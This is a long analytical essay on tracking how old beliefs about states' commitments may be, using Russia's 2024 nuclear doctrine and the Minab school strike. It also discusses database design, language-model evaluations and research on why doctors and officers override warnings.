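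Medical guidelines show how large the error from assuming a constant hazard can be. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a review of 17 American guidelines, which estimated that no more than 90 per cent were still valid after 3.6 years and that about half were out of date after 5.8. With a constant hazard that matched the first figure, it would have taken about 24 years for half to go out of date. The reviewers recommended reassessing guidelines every three years.

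Commitments can also seem to become more reliable with age even if none of them does. If half of a group of pledges are sturdy, with a hazard of 1 per cent a year, and half are fragile, with a hazard of 9 per cent, the average hazard starts at 5 per cent. After 20 years about 82 per cent of the sturdy pledges survive but only 17 per cent of the fragile ones, so the average hazard among the survivors falls to 2.3 per cent. Analysts who don't know which kind of pledge they are dealing with should therefore lower their estimate of its hazard the longer it survives, provided they have confirmed that it did. *Which Objects Stay?* does something similar by keeping a range of possible rates for each object and updating that range with experience.

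The basic formula also assumes that a lapsed commitment never returns. *Perpetua* (2025) lists this among the limitations of the standard persistence filter. Wu and colleagues allow for facts that change back. If pledges lapse at 5 per cent a year and lapsed pledges return at the same rate, the revision risk levels off at 50 per cent instead of rising towards 100. This matters for policies that alternate with the party in power.

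### Linked beliefs and hidden changes

Suppose a leader made five pledges and the successor has a 20 per cent chance of reversing each. If the decisions are independent, there is a 33 per cent chance that all five pledges are kept and a 0.03 per cent chance that all five are reversed. If the successor makes a single decision about all five, those chances are 80 and 20 per cent. On average, one pledge is reversed in either case, so a system that checked only the average would miss the risk of losing all five. If one decision could reverse them all, a plan that relied on several of them as separate safeguards would be much less safe than it looked.

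*Better Together* (2020) assigns a single survival time to each group of linked objects on a robot's map. That is too strict for most commitments, since even Khamenei's missile cap and nuclear ruling did not end at the same time. A reasonable compromise is to review linked commitments together but estimate a separate chance of reversal for each.

Unlike objects on a map, rivals can hide their intentions deliberately. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, argued that governments should save their means of deception for the occasions that matter most, because using them risks exposing them. Leaders may therefore be overconfident about a rival just when the stakes are highest. If he is right, an analyst who finds that 60 per cent of minor policy reversals come to light should assume a much lower rate for a planned attack. An analyst who used 60 per cent for both could be well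 calibrated on hundreds of routine beliefs and not discover the error. Axelrod added that better surveillance could increase the scope for deception.

### Numbers, words or ranges

Critics of the CIA experiments complained that analysts would never agree on exact figures. Zlotnick reported the reply that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but less openly. Both points have some merit. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how the CIA used Bayes's rule to estimate the risk of an Arab-Israeli war between 1974 and 1976. Each analyst kept a separate set of probabilities, and the published charts showed the range of estimates around the central one. Schweitzer found that analysts adapted to using numbers fairly easily, but warned of a constant tendency to "attribute more precision to a number than is warranted".

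The island pledge shows how much precision the inputs can support. The table starts from the estimate of 0.88 and varies the invented inputs.

| Input | Values tried | Chance that the pledge still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | 10% to 2% a year | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Chance that the new leader reversed it | 40% to 10% | 0.76 to 0.93 |
| Chance of noticing a reversal | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.76 to 0.88 |
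| All three together | Worst to best | 0.54 to 0.95 |

Reporting 0.88 alone would hide most of this uncertainty. The range conveys it, and also shows that better evidence about the new leader would help more than a better hazard rate. If an official needs something shorter, a verbal band such as "likely" implies less precision than a figure with two decimal places, but it needs a published definition because readers will otherwise apply their own.

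Expressing probabilities in words does not prevent overconfidence. When officials in Friedman's study called a statement "almost certain", it was false 32 per cent of the time. Directive 203 also starts "very likely" at 80 per cent, so a small change in an invented input could move the island pledge into a different band. The system should therefore keep the underlying numbers for scoring and for deciding on re-checks, even if the official sees only a word or a range.

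## What should a system record about such a belief, and what should the reader see?

An advisory system could store its estimate of revision risk in a belief record, a dated entry for one intention, commitment or red line. The table lists twelve fields for such a record and an error that each would prevent. Directive 203 already requires American analysts to supply some of this information, and experiments support a few of the other fields, but the record as a whole is a proposal.

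| Field | Error it prevents | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, in the form "state X will do Y if Z" | Losing the condition, as in "the United States will defend Pakistan" | Proposal |
| Who holds the intention | Treating one leader's promise as permanent policy | Proposal |
| Kind of evidence | Taking a public declaration for a private plan | Existing practice |
| Valid time | Applying a doctrine after its replacement | Tested on official guidance and simple facts |
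| Record time | Blaming an adviser for missing something the system learned later | Standard in some databases |
| Last-confirmed date | Counting a reprint as new evidence | Proposal |
| Validity conditions | Overlooking an event, such as a leader's death, that calls for a new check | Tested as end dates, but not as events |
| Indicators | Deciding after an event that it fits the old belief | Existing practice, little tested |
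| Confidence | Confusing weak evidence with old evidence | Existing practice |
| Revision risk | Treating an old belief as either certain or worthless | Tested in simulations |
| Dissent | Hiding a disagreement among analysts | Existing practice |
| Next review | Keeping a judgment only because nobody has looked at it again | Recommended for medical guidelines |

A system should record confidence and revision risk in separate fields. Confidence is how well the evidence supported the belief on the last-confirmed date, and revision risk is the risk that events since then have made the belief wrong. A well-sourced belief from 2019 may have high confidence and a high revision risk, so it needs newer evidence, whereas a rumour from yesterday needs better evidence because both its confidence and its revision risk are low.

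### Valid time and record time

*A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) illustrates the difference between valid time and record time with a university's staff list. Merrie became a full professor on 1 December 1982, but nobody entered the promotion until 15 December. A database that keeps only record time would show Merrie as an associate professor on 10 December. A database that keeps only valid time would correctly show a full professor on that date, but would not show that anyone who looked that day got the wrong answer. Only a database that keeps both times can show Merrie's real rank and the rank users would have seen.

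Users can correct a valid time when they learn more about the past, but they cannot change a record time. The system generates record times itself, and past ones are fixed, according to *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998), which calls them transaction times. An inquiry into a failed assessment needs a fixed history of record times to establish what officials could have read on a particular day.

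A system can store Russia's nuclear policy in the same way. Suppose a ministry's system received the doctrine of 19 November 2024 three weeks late. The record times below are invented.

| Declared condition for answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons | Valid time | Record time |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to the state's existence | From 2 June 2020, no end known | 3 June 2020 to 10 December 2024 |
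| Threat to the state's existence | 2 June 2020 to 19 November 2024 | From 10 December 2024 |
| Critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity | From 19 November 2024 | From 10 December 2024 |

An adviser who consulted the system on 25 November 2024 would have received the old condition. The table shows that the answer was already wrong and that the adviser could not have learned this from the system.

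Some recent memory systems for AI agents use this design. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes one that never physically deletes an old version of a fact. *TOKI* (2026) counts two entries as contradictory only if they give different values for the same thing and their valid times overlap. By that definition, the entries for Russia's old and new conditions do not contradict each other once someone has recorded an end to the old entry's valid time.

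Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested a commercial memory system that he works on. When a new value arrived for a stored item, such as a software setting, the system closed the old entry and stopped retrieving it. A small language model using this system answered 95 to 100 per cent of questions about changed facts correctly, compared with 20 to 47 per cent using ordinary retrieval. Ordinary retrieval gave the old value 15 to 40 per cent of the time when it had to give an answer, while the commercial system did so at most 3 per cent of the time.

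That rule suits software settings, but with state commitments it could let a 2021 article loaded in 2026 replace a current decree. A safer rule would compare the dates of the statements themselves and close an entry only if the new statement came from someone with the authority to change the policy. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule on state commitments.

### Corrections and changes

Snodgrass and Ahn's staff list also contains an error. Someone entered Tom as a full professor on 1 December and corrected this to associate professor on 7 December. Unlike Merrie's old rank, which had once been correct, Tom's first entry was wrong from the start.

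In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguished an update, which records a change in the world, from a revision, which adds new information about a world that has stayed the same. They argued that the two need different logical rules and that the standard rules of the time suited only revision.

Suppose, for example, that analysts know a rival has a missile brigade at exactly one of two bases, but not which. If they learn that the brigade has been at the northern base all along, they can conclude that the southern base has none. If they learn instead that a brigade has just arrived at the northern base, they can't rule out one at the southern base, because the new arrival may be a second brigade.

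The distinction also determines which old reports need attention. After an update, advice based on the belief is still sound up to the date of the change, whereas a revision makes all of that advice suspect. A belief record can show an update by adding an end date to the claim's valid time, and a revision by marking the claim as never true.

*A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change* (1994) argues that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of updating depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. One event may require both an update and a correction. Russia's decree of 19 November 2024 changed its declared nuclear policy. An analyst might also take it as evidence that Russian leaders had privately held a lower threshold for using nuclear weapons for years, which would mean correcting older assessments. A system therefore needs separate records for what Russia declares and what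 its leaders are thought to intend.

### Conclusions that depend on an old belief

Correcting one entry does not correct the papers that relied on it. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Jon Doyle designed a truth maintenance system, which stores the reasons for each conclusion. If someone withdraws a reason, the software traces the conclusions that relied on it and marks those that no longer have support.

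*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that records, for each statement, every set of assumptions under which it holds. A conclusion supported by two independent sets can then still hold if one is lost. The paper also warns against confusing not believing a statement with believing it is false. If the only evidence for a red line expires, the system no longer has grounds to assert it, but the expiry is not evidence that the rival would tolerate the act.

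Language models often make this mistake when they have to do the work themselves. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open models by telling them to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All the models initially chose correctly. After that candidate's priority was withdrawn, the models were right 93 per cent of the time when someone else had the highest score, but only 47 per cent of the time when the original candidate had it and should have kept the place.

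Asking for a short explanation before the answer raised the figure from 47 to 75 per cent. Instructions to review the remaining evidence improved results by only about three percentage points on average across four kinds of task. Storing the links in ordinary software therefore seems safer. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a checker that does this for conversations and rejects a statement if anything it depends on is no longer accepted.

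Intelligence judgments are harder to handle because many rest on several pieces of evidence, each giving only partial support. When one piece no longer holds, the conclusion may become less likely but still have some support. The software can find the affected judgments, but an analyst has to reassess how likely they are.

### Russia's declared conditions for nuclear use

The table compares the earlier policy, which President Vladimir Putin signed on 2 June 2020, with the decree of 19 November 2024. For the 2020 policy it uses *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), an informal translation by CNA, an American research organisation. For the 2024 decree it uses the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024).

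| Subject | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | On Russia, "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy" | On Russia or Belarus, creating "a critical threat to their sovereignty and (or) territorial integrity" |
| Nuclear, chemical or biological attack | On the territory of Russia or its allies | Also on Russian forces and facilities abroad |
| Attack from the air | Launch of ballistic missiles | Also a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border |
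| Action that would disrupt a nuclear response | Included | Included |
| Attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support | Not mentioned | A joint attack by both |
| Who decides | The president | The president |

The new order took effect on the day of signing and cancelled the old one, according to a Kremlin notice reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). The end of the old text's valid time is therefore unusually clear, but the start is less so. Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, wrote that the 2020 document added little to the military doctrines of 2000, 2010 and 2014. CNA's translators took their phrase about the state's existence from the official English version of the 2014 doctrine. A system that dated that condition from June 2020 would be wrong by more than five years.

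The record should also keep the exact wording, preferably in Russian. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* describes a threat to "sovereignty and territorial integrity", but the official text has "and (or)". If a system stored only the summary, an official might read in its advice that an attack had to threaten both.

A model trained before November 2024 would probably answer that Russia reserves a nuclear response to conventional attack for cases where the state's existence is at stake. It could still have estimated the risk that this answer was out of date. According to Sokov's account and the decree's date, Russia issued new texts in 2010, 2014, 2020 and 2024, which is four in the 24 years after the 2000 version, or about 17 per cent a year. Assuming a constant rate, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that a new text would have appeared by December 2026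 if the model was last updated in June 2024. Four cases are few, and a new text may change little, but the estimate would have justified a search.

A completed record for the conventional-attack condition might look like this on 5 December 2026. The record time and review date are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Russia says it may use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus critically threatens their sovereignty or territorial integrity |
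| Who holds the intention | President Putin, who takes the decision under paragraph 20 |
| Kind of evidence | Public decree, not secret military guidance |
| Valid time | From 19 November 2024, no end known |
| Record time | 10 December 2024 |
| Last-confirmed date | 2 December 2026, from a press article that treats the decree as current |
| Validity conditions | No new decree, no change of president, and no end to Russia's union with Belarus |
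| Indicators | Russian officials call a particular attack a "critical threat"; Moscow tells other governments that it is ready to use nuclear weapons |
| Confidence | Very high for the declared policy, low as a forecast of a decision |
| Revision risk | Under 1 per cent for the text; no sound estimate for private intentions |
| Dissent | Analysts disagree about whether events have already met the condition |
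| Next review | 1 March 2027, or as soon as a validity condition fails |

Putting the decree into the form "state X will do Y if Z" is useful because it shows where the decree doesn't quite fit. Russia "reserves the right" to use nuclear weapons, so the claim has to use "may" instead of "will". The other conditions need separate records because some changed in 2024 and others did not.

Suppose that analysts had drawn five conclusions from the 2020 text. Once someone enters the new decree, the software should treat them differently.

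| Earlier conclusion | Action |
|---|---|
| A conventional attack on Belarus falls outside Russia's declared conditions | Withdraw, because the new text includes Belarus |
| A mass drone attack on Russia counts only if it endangers the state's existence | Withdraw, because a new condition covers such attacks |
| A nuclear state that arms a non-nuclear attacker is not part of the attack | Flag for review, because the new text may treat its support as participation |
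| An attack that disrupts Russia's nuclear response could lead to nuclear use | Keep, because both texts include it |
| Russia is unlikely to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine | Ask an analyst for a new estimate |

The last conclusion has other support. Pronedra's *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины* (2026), an article on a Russian trade site, reports that in October 2022 India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons, and that in February 2023 China's foreign ministry called nuclear use and nuclear threats unacceptable. If the system withdrew the conclusion automatically, it would repeat the error that Park and colleagues found in language models.

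### What the decree leaves open

The decree sets no threshold for a "critical" threat, such as a number of attacks or an amount of damage. Like the 2020 text, it also lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among the principles of deterrence. So Russia has left some of the gaps in the record on purpose, and collecting more public documents is unlikely to fill them.

A state's private plans may differ from its published doctrine. Johnson, in *Russia's Deceptive Nuclear Policy*, argues that Russia must have secret guidance for using its nuclear weapons and would never publish it. PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, an analysis from a Polish research institute, concludes that Moscow lowered its declared threshold for nuclear use partly to frighten NATO governments out of supporting Ukraine. It does not judge that the danger of nuclear use in the war had grown.

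Russian views differ too. Ukrainian forces entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Pronedra reports that Andrei Pinchuk, a Russian colonel, thinks the fighting there and strikes on military infrastructure gave Moscow grounds to consider using nuclear weapons. Putin said in an interview published in May 2025 that there had been no need for them because Russia's other forces were sufficient. Putin's statement is better evidence of his own thinking, although he had reasons to sound calm.

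On 19 November 2026 Russia, China and the United States jointly declared that nobody should start a nuclear war. A system shouldn't count this as confirmation of the decree, because such a general declaration is compatible with the old conditions, the new ones or a future set.

### When the record has a gap

An incomplete record can be worse than no record. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four language models to check answers that cited internet standards. Each model saw the titles, dates and summaries of an old standard and a newer one. When they also had a complete list of replacements, the models caught at least 47 of 48 answers that relied on a replaced standard.

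The researchers then removed half the replacements from the list. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each model caught.

| Model | No list | List reads "in force" | List reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the list is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
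| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The models could have found the errors from the documents they were given, but most stopped doing so when the list showed "no replacement recorded", which was true but misled them. The warning helped three of the models, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had only amended, and Gemini rejected 6. Neither rejected any when the list showed only "in force".

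The entry "no end known" in the Russian record carries the same risk. A more informative entry would state where the system looked for a replacement, on what date, and whether it would probably have found one if one existed. The software should also be able to report a conflict between the record and a document. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, but the other models rarely or never did. Whether a more specific entry would work better than a general warning is untested.

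### The answer an adviser sees

An adviser shouldn't have to read twelve fields to get an answer. Suppose that one asks on 5 December 2026 whether a conventional attack on an airfield in Belarus could lead to a Russian nuclear response. A poor answer would be:

> No. Russia would answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons only if the existence of the Russian state were in danger. An attack on a Belarusian airfield would not meet that condition. *Information current to June 2024.*

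A better answer would be:

> Possibly. Since 19 November 2024, Russia's declared policy has covered conventional attacks on Belarus that create a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. The decree does not define "critical threat", and the Russian president would decide whether an attack had created one. Damage to one airfield may well fall short, but we do not know how he would judge it. We searched Russia's published decrees on 2 December 2026 and found no replacement. This answer will need rechecking if Russia issues a new decree or has a new president. Our March 2024 paper on Belarus relied on the old policy and needs review.

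The search and the March paper are invented, and the wording is a proposal. The better answer gives the declared policy first and includes a caution that the policy does not settle what the president would do. It also lists the events that would make the answer unsafe and the earlier advice that the adviser should stop using. The remaining fields can stay in the record for anyone who wants to check them.

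The date on the poor answer is accurate, but the adviser can't use it properly without knowing that Russia changed its policy five months later. Language models have a similar difficulty. Ahmed and colleagues found that models seldom abandoned expired advice on the basis of dates alone, though large models usually did when an end date was stated. A single date also gives the adviser equal reason to doubt every part of an answer, although the condition about disrupting Russia's nuclear response did not change in 2024. And if the date came from a 2026 article that quoted the 2020 policy, the same wrong answer would look current.

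## Do warnings about old information change what decision-makers do?

Senior American commanders approved strikes on targets in Iran despite warnings in their databases that the intelligence on those targets was severely out of date. One strike, on 28 February 2026, hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) cites sources who told CNN that the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. This is the best-documented recent case of a warning about old information failing to change a decision. The outdated belief was about a building, so only some lessons from the case apply to beliefs about intentions.

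### The school in Minab

In 2013 the school building stood inside a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to satellite images described in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, adds that the watchtowers were removed, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked out. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found a play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

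The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as part of the base, which had been correct until the conversion. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to the official target database, a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

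Officials reviewed the building several times after that without updating the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Each review would have made the entry look more current, although nobody had recorded that the building was a school.

Only the vaguer of the two warnings reached the commanders. The analyst's note, which did not reach them, concerned this particular site. The alerts, which The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) describes as part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, prompted users to verify old intelligence again. Such an alert gives a commander no reason to doubt one old entry more than another. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target,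 but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., during lessons. Just Security reported that there were three. After the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile then hit that room.

The death toll is still uncertain. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. Reuters (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva gave a figure of 150 students, and Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians. In late November, O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, put the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The counts may differ partly because only some include parents who had come to the school.

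### Did AI play a part?

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether the Maven Smart System had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026) agrees in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former officers told him that the base would have been on a list compiled by people over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. He thinks software would probably have prevented the strike, since an internet search or a comparison of old and new photographs would have revealed the school.

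Other accounts give AI a larger role. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, although sources differ on Claude's role in the system. Just Security says Maven may have taken in the DIA's old label and passed it on with "a false aura of analytical confidence". O'Connor mentions media reports that blame the strike partly on overreliance on AI.

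Many of those who say the software was not at fault are unnamed officials or former officers, and some may want to protect a programme that the military depends on. Still, an old label, an unlinked note and a bypassed alert are enough to explain the strike without any mistake by AI. AI's most plausible contribution is speed. With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI could speed up such errors.

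### The unpublished inquiry

A preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, which runs the war. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. Cohen's sources also said that, as of early July, nobody had asked the DIA for the full review of imagery and intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation replaced that review and that the delay reflected failures going back years.

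In June, senators tried to withhold the defence secretary's travel funds until the Pentagon released the report (Mascaro and Toropin, 2026, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings were almost finished but would not be released until after the 3 November elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, so the account of the bypassed alerts rests on anonymous sources.

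Central Command has changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, again drawing on Bloomberg, reported in September that Maven could now reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and that staff had to follow stricter rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases. The new flags could be more specific than the old alerts, but people can bypass them too.

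### What carries over to intentions

The problem of the unlinked note could easily occur in political intelligence too. An embassy might report that a new president no longer mentions an old red line, while the planning staff's software draws on a different collection and keeps presenting the red line as current. Old judgments are also likely to be approved repeatedly without new evidence, since a yearly assessment can copy them from the year before.

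A current photograph could have settled the question about the school in minutes. That remedy is much harder to apply to outdated beliefs about a rival state, because a photograph can't show what its leaders intend.

The law also supplies a default for buildings. According to Just Security, attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and a place normally used by civilians counts as civilian in cases of doubt. An officer who cannot check a possible school therefore knows to treat it as civilian. There is no such default for a rival's promise of restraint that may no longer hold. If planners wrongly assume that the restraint has ended, they may provoke the attack they fear, and if they wrongly assume that it continues, they may leave a base undefended.

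A war plan may contain thousands of targets, but it probably depends on only a few dozen important beliefs about what other states will do, so staff could give each belief far more attention than commanders gave a single building on the first day of the war.

### Why doctors override alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that interrupts experts. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the system may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, but the doctor can usually dismiss the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts.

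Many of those overrides were reasonable. Saul Weingart and colleagues (2003) studied 3,481 alerts in five American primary care practices, where doctors overrode 91 per cent of allergy alerts and 89 per cent of alerts about serious drug interactions. Reviewers judged more than a third of the alerts in a sample inappropriate. In three studies covered by van der Sijs's review, patients suffered an adverse drug event after 2.3 to 6 per cent of overridden alerts, so a doctor who dismisses almost every alert will seldom see any harm from it.

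People are more likely to ignore warnings that are repeated. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders sent to 112 primary care clinicians and found that acceptance fell by about 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same visit. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose.

The same habit could form in a military headquarters. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 targets carry an age warning and that three of the 300 have changed. An officer who dismisses every warning will be right 99 per cent of the time, but three strikes will hit the wrong thing. Checking all 300 at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours of work, or four hours for 25 analysts. That is a long delay during a battle but a short one before a war whose date the attackers choose, as the United States and Israel did in February.

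Doctors pay more attention to warnings when the system ranks them by severity. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity, and its staff complied with 29 per cent of them, against 10 per cent at the other hospital. They also complied with all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34 per cent at the other hospital, but mainly because the software did not let them continue otherwise.

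### Trust in the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when better evidence is available. It could lead an adviser to rely on an answer and ignore the caution attached to it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested for this bias in a security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then learned what a human analyst or an AI system had concluded and could change their answer. Only some descriptions presented the analyst or system as highly competent.

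People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people changed their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how the adviser was described. A short introductory course might therefore make officials trust the software more without making them better at judging it. The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences, so the size of the effect could be quite different among commanders.

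Warnings can also make people less alert to anything that has no warning. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while students without an aid noticed 97 per cent of them. An advisory system that flags some beliefs as old may similarly lead its users to treat the rest as checked. This is another reason to show whether the system has searched for a change.

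The military setting could strengthen these effects. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI models reveal little about over-reliance under time pressure and in a hierarchy. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions" while AI turns hours of work into seconds. Both can be true only if the people deciding still have time to disagree. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough when that time shrinks, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

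### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty makes readers ignore an assessment altogether, as officials sometimes fear. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC's news website. Readers noticed when a figure came with a numerical range, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more.

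Officials can also become more careful when they see probabilities as numbers. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals hypothetical scenarios that expressed the chances of success either as percentages or in words. Those who saw percentages were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather further information, which is what a warning about an old belief needs to make officials do. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, so it may be better to give officials the revision risk than to ask them to estimate it.

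Wording also matters with language models. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. These were single answers read without time pressure, and someone who sees the same phrase above every answer for a month may stop reading it.

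### Four ways to enforce a warning

The studies above mostly concern what people do when they can ignore a warning. A system can also require users to respond. The table compares four designs using medical trials, because nobody seems to have tested these designs on beliefs about other states.

| Design | What the user has to do | Result in medicine | Cost in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive label | Nothing | Doctors dropped the risky order after 28% of alerts | Almost none |
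| Acknowledgement | Click or type a response | 25%, no better than the label | A few seconds each time |
| Block until a re-check | Wait for someone to verify | 57%, against 13.5% under normal practice | Possibly hours, or no end at all |
| Named person | Justify the override on the record | Inappropriate prescriptions fell from 23% to 5%, against 24% to 13% without it | A minute or two |

The figures for the label and the acknowledgement come from one randomised trial by Brian Strom and colleagues (2010), which tested alerts about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with common painkillers. Nearly 2,000 clinicians received either a passive alert or one that required a response. Requiring a response made no significant difference to their prescribing, probably because clicking becomes automatic. A commander under pressure to approve hundreds of targets would presumably click even faster.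 An acknowledgement does record that the user saw the warning, which could help a later inquiry but would not protect the people in a targeted building.

Strom's team tested the block in a separate trial with warfarin and an antibiotic, so its 57 per cent is not directly comparable with the 25 per cent in the other trial. The near-total block clearly changed behaviour, but it also delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs at once, and the researchers stopped the trial early. A block on old target entries has a similar risk of harmful delay if an enemy launcher is about to fire, but that risk hardly existed for a fixed building on a list prepared long before the war.

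When a belief about a rival's intentions may be out of date, it would be safer for the system to answer questions about it but block approval of any plan that assumes it still holds. If the system refuses to answer a question about Iran's missile range until someone confirms the 2,000-kilometre limit, the official may rely on that figure from memory, without any warning. Since outsiders may never be able to confirm a secret policy, planners also need another way to lift the block. They could show that the plan still works if the belief is wrong, for example by adding missile defences at Diego Garcia.

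The evidence for naming a person comes from a trial by Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) in 47 American primary care practices. One intervention asked clinicians to justify any antibiotic they ordered for an infection that antibiotics do not help. The patient's record showed either the justification or a note that none had been given. Prescribing fell in every group, but by seven percentage points more with this intervention than with no intervention. The effect partly wore off in the year after the prompts stopped, when the prescribing rate in that group rose from about 6 to 10 per cent.

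This design suits a crisis better than a block because it takes little time and always lets the decision go ahead. Its success depends on who will read the justification. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and found that people think more carefully when they expect to explain themselves to an audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. When they know what the audience wants, they tend to go along with it. An officer who answers only to a commander in a hurry would therefore have a reason to override the warning.

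Events around the Minab strike suggest this difficulty is real. In 2025 the DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his job after an agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Cohen's source thought fear of a similar embarrassment had kept anyone from ordering the DIA's full review of Minab. If the Pentagon never publishes its findings, the next officer asked to sign an override will have little reason to expect anyone outside the chain of command to ask about it.

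Legal responsibility could be a fallback if warnings are ignored. Just Security argues that dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, fits the case better than a war crime, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. A signed override would make it much easier to establish who had seen the warning. But it could also put the blame on a junior officer for a pace that superiors had set, so the person with the authority to delay the operation should sign it.

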